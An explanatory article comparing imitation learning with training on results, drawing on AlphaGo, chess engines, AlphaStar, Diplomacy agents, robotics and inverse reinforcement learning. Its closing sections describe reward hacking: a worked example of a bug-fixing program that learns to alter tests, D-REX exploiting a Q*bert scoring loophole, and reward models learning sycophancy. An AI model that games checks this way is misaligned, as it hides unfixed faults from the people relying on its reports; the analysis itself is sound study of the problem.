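Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the KGS collection as amateur games, so their result does not show how well a network trained to copy top professionals would have played. Barratt and Pan (2019), in *Playing Go without Game Tree Search Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network on 53,000 professional games and report only that it had passed the level of intermediate amateurs without search or self-play. This is weak evidence of a limit, because they had far fewer games than the AlphaGo team,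 but it shows that training on professional games does not guarantee professional-level play.

### The AlphaGo Zero runs and matches

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero twice, starting from random play each time. After each run, AlphaGo Zero played a 100-game match against an earlier program that had started from human data. The opponents were AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by 4–1 in March 2016, and AlphaGo Master, which won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals in January 2017.

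| | Shorter run | Longer run |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 3 days | 40 days |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Network size | 20 blocks | 40 blocks |
| Opponent | AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Master |
| Result for AlphaGo Zero | 100–0 | 89–11 |

They also rated the programs in a tournament with five seconds of thinking time per move. AlphaGo Fan is the version that beat Fan Hui.

| Program | Human games in training | Elo rating |
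|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | None | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes, at the start | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes, at the start | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes, at the start | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | None | 3,055 |

The match against Master agrees well with the ratings. AlphaGo Zero's lead of 327 points gives it an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−327/400)) = 0.868,

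or about 87 wins in 100 games. Chance alone would typically move the total by three or four games, so 89 wins is close to what the ratings predict. The match allowed each player two hours of thinking time, so AlphaGo Zero's lead did not depend on fast play.

The 100–0 score sets only a lower limit on the rating gap. A program with a true win rate of 97% would win 100 games in a row about 5% of the time, so the score is good evidence of a lead of at least 600 points. The longer run's rating cannot show how much larger the lead was, because a smaller network with much less training played the match.

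Without search, AlphaGo Zero's 40-day network had a rating of 3,055, about 150 points above Fan Hui's published rating and only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which searched with 176 graphics processors. The human-trained policy of 2016 was rated 1,517 without search. Both policies learned by imitation, but AlphaGo Zero's imitated a very strong search. Its network was also much larger, so only part of the difference in ratings comes from imitating better moves.

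Search raised AlphaGo Zero's rating by another 2,130 points. The network alone may not have been superhuman in the strictest sense of beating the best living player, since AlphaGo Lee was rated 684 points higher than the network and still lost a game to Lee Sedol.

### Whether human data held the earlier programs back

Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, say the new program is strong because it is "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The match scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the programs differed in several ways.

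Differences in architecture could explain the whole margin shown by AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained four networks on the same two million self-play games. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's type of network with a residual network, whose shortcuts between layers make deep networks easier to train, added more than 600 Elo points. Combining the policy and value functions in one network added about 600 more. The total gain of about 1,200 points was unrelated to whether the program learned from people. AlphaGo Lee also had some advantages, including running on 48 of Google's specialised processors while AlphaGo Zero ran on four.

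AlphaGo Lee also did much more than imitate human play. Its value function learned from games that AlphaGo played against itself using search, and the researchers repeated this process several times. They describe this repeated training as a first step towards AlphaGo Zero's method.

AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used the same architecture, learning algorithm and search algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. But it still differed in three ways: it began by imitating human games, its input included hand-chosen features of the board, and its search used rollouts. Any of these could have contributed to its defeat, as could a difference in training time, since Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues do not say how long Master trained. A better test would be to train two otherwise identical programs, one starting from random parameters and the other from parameters trained to imitate human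 play, with the same amount of self-play for both.

Master's 60–0 record against professionals is also evidence that a program can start from human data and still become superhuman. A program with a true win rate of 95% would win 60 games in a row less than 5% of the time, so Master was almost certainly far stronger than the professionals it played. It had first learned to imitate people, and self-play then made it much stronger than they were. Starting from human data might still have left it with habits that self-play could not remove, but the 89–11 score cannot show this.

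The comparison on one architecture is therefore better evidence for the value of self-play than either match. It shows that a program trained only on human data ends up weaker than one that learns from its own games, but it does not show whether a program that goes on to self-play is better off without the human data.

### Rediscovering human play and moving past it

AlphaGo Zero's games changed in a recognisable order as it trained. After three hours it concentrated on capturing stones, as a human beginner might. After 19 hours its play reflected the basics of territory and of which groups of stones would survive. By 70 hours its games contained several battles at once, and one game was won by half a point.

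Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also tracked joseki, the standard sequences of corner moves. AlphaGo Zero discovered several that professionals use. It played some of them often for a time, then shifted towards variations unknown in human play. It could have learned the known sequences sooner from human games, but if it had been trained only to copy those games, nothing in its training would have led it to abandon the sequences.

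Human beginners learn early about ladders, which are chains of threatened captures that can run across the whole board. AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training. The original AlphaGo had less need to discover ladders because its designers had included their outcomes in its input.

### Move 37

AlphaGo's best-known departure from human play came before AlphaGo Zero, in the second game against Lee Sedol. Professional commentators at first thought move 37 was a mistake. Hassabis (2026) says in *From games to biology and beyond* that the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later. After the match, Google estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move.

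A perfect copy of human play would choose such a move about once in every 10,000 similar positions. At a temperature near zero it would never choose it, because it would always play the most common human move. That move must have a probability of at least 1 in 362, since a Go board has 361 points and a player can also pass. A low temperature rules out any other good move that people rarely consider for the same reason.

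AlphaGo could choose the move because human-like probabilities only guided its search, and good evaluations could outweigh them. A model that imitates humans without search has no evaluations to outweigh the move's low frequency in human play.

In a statement published by Google Arts & Culture, Hassabis points out that anyone can play an original move in Go by playing at random, but that a move is creative only if it is also effective. If a model trained only to imitate human players samples at a high temperature, it will play many moves that people would not, and most of them will be bad. AlphaGo could distinguish good unlikely moves from bad ones because it had learned from the results of games.

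The figure of 1 in 10,000 must be an estimate based on similar positions, because mid-game Go positions hardly ever repeat and nobody can count how often people play a certain move in one. It describes the typical player in the data rather than the best.

Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, to which Google gave the same probability of 1 in 10,000, led to AlphaGo's only defeat in the match. A program that copied typical human play would almost never have found that move either, although a human did. AlphaGo may have overlooked it for a similar reason, because its search spent little time on replies to which its human-trained policy assigned low probability. Learning without human games would remove that bias, but not every blind spot, as later defeats of superhuman Go programs showed.

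## The same comparison in chess, StarCraft, Diplomacy and robotics

Go has exact rules, two players and no hidden information, so AlphaGo's results may not carry over to other tasks. Researchers have made similar comparisons in chess, the video game StarCraft II, the board game Diplomacy and robotics, though they have rarely changed only the training signal. In chess and StarCraft, programs trained to copy human play again fell short of the strongest players, and programs did better when they learned from a better teacher, used search or trained on game results. Diplomacy is different because a program that plays too differently from humans can lose the cooperation it needs to win.

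### Chess programs that copy people

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) presents Maia, a family of nine networks trained to predict human chess moves. Each network learned from 12 million Lichess games between players in a single 100-point rating band, and the bands run from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999. Maia's design is based on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero, but Maia learned from human games instead of self-play. It plays the move it predicts a human would be most likely to make, without search.

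The copies play better than the people they learned from. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives Maia 1100's Lichess blitz rating as 1487, almost 300 points above 1199, the top of its training band. By the Elo formula, it should score about 84 points in 100 games against a player rated 1199. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. For the same reason, ChessFormer played better than the players it learned from when its moves were sampled at a low temperature.

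Maia, which imitates many human chess players, still makes the mistakes those players share. When a person makes a terrible blunder, such as giving away the queen, Maia predicts the exact move more than 25% of the time. Maia plays the move it predicts, so in those cases it would have made the same blunder.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg note that 12 million self-play games are enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman play. The number of games therefore can't explain why Maia stayed at amateur level. But Leela searches ahead before every move in both training games and matches, so its games contain much better moves and take far more computing power to produce. As in Go, the stronger player was worse at predicting human moves. The best version of Leela matched 46.0% of the moves of 1900-rated players, while Maia 1900 matched 52.9%.

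In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network trained to copy human games could keep up with much better players. Their network, Allie, learned from 91 million Lichess blitz games and received both players' ratings as input, so a user could choose its playing level. It also learned to predict who would win. Several versions of Allie, along with Maia, played 7,483 games against 2,412 people. The table shows how each performed against players rated about 2500, who are better than 99.6% of Lichess players.

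| Program | Search | Performance rating |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | No | 2138 |
| Allie, sampling at a temperature of 1 | No | 2136 |
| Allie, always playing its top choice | No | 2260 |
| Allie, 50 simulations per move | Yes | 2318 |
| Allie, 50 simulations on average, more in difficult positions | Yes | 2528 |

Both versions of Allie without search had a target level of 2500 against these opponents. The sampling version fell 364 points short. Always playing the top choice made up about a third of that shortfall, so a low temperature helped but was not enough to match strong players.

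The version that reached 2528 ran more simulations where Allie predicted that a person would think longer. It used the same network as the sampling version, so the gain of almost 400 points came from search. The evaluations that guided the search came entirely from the results of human games. Like the version of AlphaGo that added search after training only to imitate people, Allie improved by using results when it chose a move, without training on games against itself.

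The copies may be weak because, like AlphaGo's human-trained policy, they had to predict strong players' moves without calculating ahead as those players do. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) supports this explanation. Adding search to Maia made it both stronger and better at predicting people's moves, and its predictions improved most for highly rated players. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had found that search made Maia's predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate, but they used different search settings.

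### The same kind of training with a stronger teacher

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on Stockfish's evaluations instead of human moves, in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (first released as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*). They took only the positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds per legal move estimating the chance of winning after it. The transformer learned to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. It then played, without search, by choosing the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

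The network reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people. In a tournament among programs, it was rated 2299 and its Stockfish teacher 2711, a gap at which the network should score about 9 points in 100 games against its teacher. Maia and this network both learned by supervised prediction, with no reward for winning. This network could reach grandmaster level because its teacher played far above that level. As with AlphaGo Zero, which imitated its own search, how strong the network can become depends on the teacher and not on the prediction loss.

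However, Maia learned from one chosen move per position, while Ruoss and colleagues' main network learned from a value for every legal move, including the bad ones. The researchers also trained small networks to predict only Stockfish's preferred move, which is ordinary behavioural cloning and a closer match for Maia. With the same number of training examples, these networks were about 250 Elo points weaker than those that predicted values. Ruoss and colleagues rated them only against each other, so the experiment does not show how a pure copy of Stockfish's moves would do against people.

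A stronger teacher also helps only if the student can learn what it adds. A small network trained on Stockfish's estimates solved 84.0% of chess puzzles when Stockfish had 50 milliseconds per move, and 83.3% when it had half a second. The student was already well below the weaker teacher, so the teacher's level wasn't limiting it.

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained some networks on human games from Lichess and others of the same design on games that Leela had played against itself with search. (Their design is unrelated to the ChessFormer models discussed earlier.) In early experiments, the networks trained on self-play games were almost equally strong whether those games came from a convolutional network or a transformer. Monroe and colleagues conclude that the strength of the network generating the games matters far more than its design. This is plausible,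 but the experiment varied only the design, so it supports only the claim that design matters little. They judge the human-trained networks mainly by how well they predict people's moves, with an accuracy of 57.1% at best, and the self-play networks by how well they play, so the results do not directly compare the two groups' strength.

The ratings of all these programs also depend heavily on their opponents. Ruoss and colleagues' network was rated 2895 on Lichess against people but 2299 against mostly other programs. People may resign lost positions that the network would have failed to win, and programs may punish its occasional tactical errors more reliably. People and programs also rarely play each other there, so their ratings may not be on the same scale.

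### AlphaStar: from human replays to a league

StarCraft II players gather resources, build bases and command hundreds of units in real time, with much of the map hidden. DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned to predict the actions in replays of games by players with a matchmaking rating above 3,500. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a later benchmark built on the same system, equates this rating with the top 22% of players. AlphaStar then trained on a smaller set of replays from players rated above 6,200, which raised its win rate against the game's built-in "elite" bot by nine percentage points, according to the survey *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021).

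*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) ranked the copy above 84% of human players. The copy was better than only about a quarter of its demonstrators, who were in the top 22%. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) places it lower, in the game's gold league, which is for mid-level players. After reinforcement learning, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players and reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three of the game's races, but it was not superhuman in the sense of beating the best living player.

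Ordinary self-play would have been risky, because StarCraft strategies can beat each other in circles. DeepMind instead trained a league of programs with three roles:

- Main agents played against themselves and everyone else in the league, and aimed to beat all of them.
- Main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents.
- League exploiters looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole.

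Once an exploiter had found a weakness, a saved version of it stayed in the league as an opponent. The exploiter then restarted from the network trained to imitate human play, to keep the league's strategies varied. Human data therefore kept influencing training long after the first phase.

*AI and Wargaming* points out that AlphaStar did no search, so everything it gained after the copying phase came from training its policy further. AlphaGo's policy, by contrast, gained only about one amateur rank from self-play and needed search to play like a professional. AlphaStar shows that a program can go far beyond a copy without explicitly looking ahead, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from the reward, because the league also supplied varied opponents and a large amount of practice. In one 14-day league, each agent played up to 200 years of StarCraft.

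Removing the human data had a much greater effect in StarCraft than in Go. According to *AI and Wargaming*, AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level only when it started from human demonstrations. This is likely because a player has to gather resources, build the right structures and train an army before it can win a fight, and random actions almost never do these things in a useful order. A longer run or a better method of exploration might still let a program learn StarCraft from scratch, but the result shows that AlphaGo Zero's success without human games depended partly on the game of Go.

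### Diplomacy: when other people are part of the task

In Diplomacy, seven players command the armies and fleets of European powers and give their orders at the same time. A player often needs another's support to capture a territory. In the "no-press" version, players cannot send messages, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

In two-player games like Go, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, a program that finds an optimal strategy through self-play will at least break even on average against any opponent, provided it plays both sides equally often. Self-play has no such guarantee in Diplomacy, where seven players can help each other. Several stable ways of playing may exist, and a strategy that works well with one set of players may fail with another.

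Driving is a simple example of the problem. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. A program that practises only against copies of itself will settle on one side, and either side works perfectly against those copies. If it settles on the left in a country where 90% of people keep right, it will succeed only 10% of the time with human drivers. More self-play will not help, because its practice games contain no evidence about what people do. A program that copied the local drivers would keep right 90% of the time and succeed 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A program that used human data to predict other drivers and then chose the best response would always keep right and succeed 90% of the time.

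Researchers have observed a similar drift in Diplomacy. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) compared agents that learned from self-play but got their candidate moves from different sources. In one version, a network trained on human games proposed the moves and stayed fixed during training. In the other, the proposing network also learned from self-play. Keeping the human-trained network fixed and stopping training early each produced strategies that worked better against programs that imitated people. The paper calls these results preliminary, and the agents didn't face real people, so the results are only moderate evidence of how they would have done against them.

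Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept their agent close to human play while it learned to win. In its simplest form, this approach looks for the policy π with the highest value of

average reward − λ × average of log[π(a | s) / h(a | s)],

where h is a policy that imitates people and both averages are over the actions that π chooses. The second term is zero when π equals h and grows as they move apart. The number λ sets how much a departure from human play costs. If Q(a) is the expected reward for action a, the best policy makes each probability proportional to

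h(a | s) × e^(Q(a)/λ).

In the three-move position, suppose a win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and λ is 0.1. The probability of the best move, C, then rises from 5% to 47%, and the win rate rises from the copy's 52.75% to 65%. A very large λ reproduces the copy, while a λ near zero gives a policy that always plays C and wins 80% of the time. A move that people never play has zero probability for every λ, so this method stays compatible with people but cannot discover such moves.

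In that position the penalty only makes the policy weaker, because the win rates are fixed. In Diplomacy, the reward for an order depends on what the other players do, and the human-like policy also predicts their behaviour. Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent called Diplodocus this way and entered two versions in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Both versions had a higher average score than every other participant who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third in an Elo-style rating. The tournament shows that an agent can stay close to human play and still outperform most of the people it plays with, but it does not show that the agent would beat the best Diplomacy players.

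In Go, human data are a shortcut to good moves, and AlphaGo Zero could do without them because it could find better moves from the rules alone. In Diplomacy, the data also show how other players behave, including conventions that cannot be derived from the rules. Human data matter even more in the full game, where players negotiate in ordinary language. Meta's Cicero, which played that version in 2022, combined a language model trained on human games with planning that stayed close to human play.

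### Robots that practise after a demonstration

Most robot demonstrations come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely. The operator often has a poor view of the work, feels little of the force on the robot's fingers, and pauses to check before each delicate step. The cloning loss does not measure how long the task takes, so the cloned policy learns the pauses too.

The operator's precision limits the copy too. Suppose a peg fits if the robot places it within 1 mm of the centre of a hole, and the operator's errors follow a bell curve centred on the hole with a standard deviation of 1 mm. The operator succeeds on 68% of first attempts, and so does a copy with the same spread of errors. A copy that always moves to the operator's average position would succeed every time. But if a misleading camera angle shifts the operator's average by 1.5 mm, the operator still succeeds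 30% of the time, while the averaging copy always misses. As in the chess examples, averaging removes random errors but not shared ones.

Training on results can improve both precision and speed. An attempt that misses the hole gets no reward, however closely it resembles a demonstration. The discount factor makes a quick success worth more than a slow one. With a discount of 0.99 per step and ten steps per second, a success is worth 0.61 after 5 seconds and 0.78 after 2.5 seconds. Training therefore favours removing pauses, even if every demonstration contained them.

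*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contains the best-controlled test of this idea. In its system, HIL-SERL, the robot starts with human demonstrations and then practises on real equipment, and a person takes over when an attempt goes wrong. Reinforcement learning uses the demonstrations, the corrections and the robot's own attempts to maximise a reward for completing the task. The paper compares HIL-SERL with a version of DAgger that only imitates the person, using the same amount of demonstrations and corrections for both. In the tasks whose learning curves the paper shows, HIL-SERL's success rate rose to 100%, the person eventually stopped intervening, and the robot completed the task faster as training went on.

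Later tests on other tasks were less favourable to HIL-SERL. *Res-HIL* (2026) tried it on five tasks, and it never solved either of the two that involved handling cables. The new method in that paper keeps a policy that imitates people and uses reinforcement learning to add corrections to its actions. It succeeded in 92% of attempts at a cable task that used three cameras. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested another successor, PACT, on five tasks with real robots:

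| Measure | HIL-SERL | PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 58.0% | 82.5% |
| Share of training steps controlled by a person | 47.1% | 32.3% |
| Success rate on assembly, the hardest task | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Training time for assembly | 140 minutes | 122 minutes |

Researchers who propose a new method choose the tasks and training budgets for the comparison, so these figures may overstate the successors' advantage. Still, the figures show that a reward does not guarantee success within a few hours of practice, and that people may do a large part of the work during training.

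The gain in speed also varies. In *Res-HIL*, the new method averaged 5.46 seconds per successful task, only 6% less than the 5.83 seconds for an imitation method with 100 demonstrations. With 20 demonstrations, the imitation method took 7.73 seconds. HIL-SERL was the fastest method on the three insertion tasks, at 2.04 to 2.65 seconds, but it failed on the cables. This may be because adding corrections to an imitating policy keeps more of the demonstrators' pace, while learning the whole policy from rewards gives the robot more freedom to change that pace and more ways to fail.

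Other groups have applied the same sequence more widely or tried to reduce the human work. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, used demonstrations followed by practice and corrections to train π*0.6 (2025), a large model meant for many tasks. *HiFun* (2026) trains robot hands on tool-use tasks in which a small error in contact or timing often causes failure. It starts with 100 automatically generated runs instead of human recordings, and a person helps only with later fine-tuning. The paper compares it with HIL-SERL and with two imitation methods that learned from 200 successful human demonstrations per task.

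### Which comparisons isolate the training signal

The table compares each copy with the program that went further, and lists what changed besides the use of results.

| Case | Copy | Program that went further | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia and Leela | Maia 1100: rated 1487 | Leela: superhuman | Search, and much better training games |
| Allie against 2500-rated players | 2136, or 2260 with its top choice | 2528 | Search only, with no further training |
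| Maia and the Stockfish student | Maia against 2500-rated players: 2138 | 2895 against people | Teacher, network and prediction target; neither trained to win |
| AlphaStar | Above 84% of players | Above 99.8% | League opponents and far more practice |
| Diplodocus | Served as a guide to human play | First and third of the tournament's participants | Planning and self-play |
| HIL-SERL | Lower success with equal human input | Up to 100% success | The robot's own attempts |

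HIL-SERL comes closest to isolating the training signal, because both methods received the same human help and the extra attempts are part of learning from results. But it covers only a few tasks, and imitation might have improved on some of them with more demonstrations. Allie gives an equally clean comparison of a different kind, because the network stayed the same and only the use of predicted results during play changed.

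AlphaStar's before-and-after figures measure the combined effect of rewards, varied opponents and practice, and dividing the gain among them would require further experiments. Maia and Leela differ in both training signal and search, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of either. The Stockfish student was not trained on results, so its performance shows the effect of a better teacher instead. The Diplomacy tournament tested complete agents, so it cannot separate the benefit of the reward from that of planning or of staying close to human play.

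## Where the score comes from and how it can mislead

For every program in these comparisons that learned from results, someone had to decide what counted as a good result. Outcome optimisation still depends on people, but they decide how to score the task instead of demonstrating it. Some scores come from exact rules and others from human judgement or guesswork. A program that becomes very good at raising its score will also exploit any mistakes in the scoring.

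### Rules, checks and comparisons

The rules of a game are the most reliable source of a score. Anyone who applies Go's computer scoring rules to a finished board gets the same winner, and a computer can do this millions of times with very little computation. Few tasks outside games have rules like these.

Automatic checks, such as tests for a software patch or the known answer to a mathematical problem, are the nearest equivalent. They take few resources to run and give consistent results, but they cover only what their designer thought to include. A patch can pass every test and still fail on an untested input, and faulty reasoning can produce a correct answer.

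For some tasks, people can recognise good work but cannot write a check for it. Paul Christiano and colleagues addressed this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). A person compares two attempts and picks the better one, and a network called a reward model learns to give each attempt a number that fits such choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the numbers for two attempts, the usual formula is

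probability that people prefer B to A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(B) − r(A)))).

If B scores 3 and A scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose B 88% of the time. This is the Elo formula on a different scale, with one unit of reward equal to about 174 Elo points. Once the reward model is trained, it can score the program's practice attempts, so people do not have to judge every one.

A reward model also learns people's biases. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites research on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. If the people who compare answers favour the agreeable ones, training on their choices can make a model more agreeable and less truthful.

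### Guessing the reward behind a demonstration

Scores can also come from demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would make the demonstrator's behaviour optimal or nearly optimal, then trains a policy to maximise that reward.

Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere explains any demonstration, because it makes every policy equally good. Suppose an operator drives a robot 100 metres along a corridor before time runs out. The operator's driving is optimal under a reward of 1 for stopping at exactly 100 metres and 0 for stopping anywhere else. It is also optimal under a reward for every metre covered, if the operator could not have gone faster. A faster robot would stop at 100 metres under the first reward and keep going under the second.

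Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues review two older ways to choose among the possible rewards in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* (2022). One of them, feature matching, dates from 2004. It describes behaviour by a few measured quantities, such as time taken and energy used, and finds a policy with the same averages as the demonstrator. If the true cost is a weighted sum of those quantities, the policy's cost equals the demonstrator's whatever the weights, so the policy cannot outperform the demonstrator.

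Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, from 2008, treats demonstrations as noisy attempts at good behaviour and assumes that an attempt's probability falls exponentially as its reward decreases. It estimates the weights of the reward function from the demonstrations, and the trainer can then deploy the behaviour with the highest estimated reward. This can remove random errors, much as sampling at a low temperature does. But a few demonstrations that don't fit the assumed noise can shift the estimate considerably.

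Rankings provide information that good demonstrations alone do not. If the trainer knows that a run of 60 metres is better than one of 20, and that 100 is better than 60, the reward for stopping at exactly 100 metres no longer fits, because it scores the two shorter runs equally. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, prove more generally that a learned reward can make an expert optimal while failing to separate a poor policy from a terrible one. A ranking can correct such a reward.

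They also calculate how fast comparisons narrow down the possible rewards. If comparisons are random, each one rules out about half of the remaining rewards on average, so seven would rule out about 99% of the original set. Real comparisons are not random in this sense, so the figure is only a guide.

### T-REX and D-REX

In T-REX, an earlier 2019 method from the same group, a person ranks the demonstrations from worst to best. A network then learns to give each state a reward so that higher-ranked demonstrations have higher totals, using the same formula as for human comparisons. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to maximise this reward. Brown and colleagues report that the resulting policies typically beat the best demonstration by a wide margin.

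D-REX removes the need for a person to rank anything. It creates worse behaviour on purpose:

1. Behavioural cloning fits a policy to the demonstrations.
2. The trainer runs this copy with different amounts of noise. At a noise level of 25%, the copy takes a random action a quarter of the time and its usual action otherwise.
3. The trainer ranks the runs by noise level, on the assumption that more noise means worse performance.
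4. A reward network learns to give higher totals to the less noisy runs, as in T-REX.
5. Reinforcement learning trains a new policy on the learned reward.

For Atari games, Brown and colleagues used five noise levels, from 2% to 100%, with 20 runs at each. Each pair of runs from different levels gave one comparison, so ten demonstrations produced 4,000 comparisons without any human judgement.

In the corridor, a copy without noise might cover 100 metres, one with 50% noise might cover 50, and one that acts entirely at random might cover 5. A reward that rises with distance fits this ranking, and it would give an even higher score to 150 metres, which no run reached. The new policy can then learn to go further than the operator. But a reward that rises up to 100 metres and then falls fits the ranking equally well. D-REX therefore depends on the network extending the trend correctly beyond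 the runs it was trained on.

D-REX also depends on noise damaging mainly the useful parts of the behaviour. If the operator always keeps close to the left wall for no good reason, random actions disrupt this habit too, so the learned reward may favour keeping left. Like sampling at a low temperature, D-REX can help with random errors but may preserve a demonstrator's consistent ones.

### When a learned reward is good enough

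Brown and colleagues prove that a policy trained on a learned reward will beat the demonstrator if

best possible return − demonstrator's return > d + 2e / (1 − γ).

Here e is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, and γ is the discount factor. The proof treats the learned reward as a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. d measures how far the trained policy's behaviour is from the best policy's, and is the largest difference between their discounted totals for any one feature.

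Suppose the reward for each step is between 0 and 0.1, and γ is 0.99, so the highest possible return is 10. If the learned reward is never wrong by more than 0.01 and d is zero, the right-hand side is 2 × 0.01 / 0.01 = 2. If the best policy earns the full 10, the trained policy is certain to beat any demonstrator who earns less than 8. If the error can reach 0.05, the right-hand side is 10, and the trained policy is no longer guaranteed to beat any demonstrator.

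The condition is sufficient but not necessary for a policy to beat the demonstrator. It is easiest to meet when the demonstrator is far from optimal. Checking it requires knowing the true reward, which the method is meant to infer.

### What D-REX achieved

Brown and colleagues tested D-REX on two simulated robots and seven Atari games. The demonstrations came from reinforcement learning programs whose training the researchers had stopped early. The table shows some of the results, scored by each task's true measure, which D-REX never received.

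| Task | Best demonstration | Cloned policy | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (robot) | 188 | −116 | 973 |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 95 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 801 |
| Pong | 14 | 9 | −10 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks, all except Pong. To test whether it had learned more than how to stay alive, the researchers also trained a program whose only reward was 1 point for every moment of play. D-REX did better than this program in every game except Pong.

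The D-REX figures are the best of three training runs, so a typical run may have done worse. None of the demonstrators was human, and they were also weak, which makes them easiest to improve on under the theorem. The results show that a program can infer a useful reward from mediocre play, but not that D-REX could take a program from expert human play to superhuman play.

D-REX scored 22,544 in Q*bert by using a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points. Its greatest success by game score would therefore be a failure to someone who wanted a program to play Q*bert as the game's designers intended.

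### Other routes past the demonstrator

In the method Ziebart and colleagues propose, the trainer lists the quantities to minimise, and the method searches for behaviour that is better than the demonstrations on all of them at once, so nobody has to guess the exact reward. Suppose one person completes a task in 10 seconds with four jolts, and another takes 14 seconds with two. A policy that takes 9 seconds with one jolt is better than both, whatever the relative weight of speed and smoothness. A policy that takes 11 seconds with one jolt beats only the second person on both measures, so it is superhuman with respect to 50% of the demonstrations.

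With more demonstrations, it may become impossible to beat them all. One reckless person might finish in 6 seconds with 20 jolts, a time that no smooth policy can match. Ziebart and colleagues therefore minimise what they call subdominance, which measures how far a policy is from beating the demonstrations by chosen margins. They found that outliers affected this method less than the maximum-entropy method in a task where people moved a cursor to a target.

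Two methods from 2025 rely more on practice. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents ILDE, which never receives the true reward. Instead, a network learns to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and the learner is rewarded for behaviour that looks like the demonstrator's. ILDE adds a bonus for trying actions whose effects are uncertain, and another for reaching situations that a model trained on the demonstrations predicts badly.

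Zhao and colleagues report that ILDE beat the demonstrators on Atari games and simulated robots. The second bonus can help when unfamiliar situations tend to be valuable, as they often are in a game where a player has to survive to see anything new. But the researchers acknowledge that rewarding curiosity may lead the agent to optimise something the demonstrations never implied. Their theoretical guarantee covers the combined objective of imitation and curiosity, but not the conjecture that this objective leads to better performance than the expert's.

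*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* presents DIIQN, a program that does receive the true reward. Its demonstrations show only the states the expert passed through, so it infers the missing actions from its own experience. It follows the expert but relies more on its own learning when it estimates that it can do better. Its returns were up to 130% higher than those of a standard reinforcement learning program without demonstrations.

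| Method | What it uses besides demonstrations | Practice on the task |
|---|---|---|
| T-REX | A person's ranking of the demonstrations | Yes |
| D-REX | The assumption that noise makes a policy worse | Yes |
| Subdominance minimisation | A list of costs to reduce | Needs a way to find low-cost behaviour |
| ILDE | Bonuses for uncertain and unfamiliar situations | Yes |
| DIIQN | The true reward | Yes |

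Several of these papers call their methods imitation learning, but each method adds information that behavioural cloning lacks. These methods' successes therefore do not contradict the proof that a perfect copy gets its demonstrators' average score.

### Why optimisation finds the gap

Suppose a program has to fix software bugs, and its reward is 1 if the patch passes the tests. An honest attempt passes 30% of the time, and when it passes, the software works. The program can also alter the tests, which earns the reward 90% of the time but never fixes the bug.

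| Share of attempts that alter the tests | Average reward | Faults really fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30.6% | 29.7% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 15.0% |
| 99% | 89.4% | 0.3% |

Policy-gradient training will move a program from the first row towards the last, because altering the tests earns more than the program's average reward. It finds this rare way to cheat by the same process that found the rare winning move in the three-move position. Anyone who looked only at the reward would think the program had become almost three times as good. A program that perfectly copied people who altered the tests 1% of the time would have stayed in the first row.

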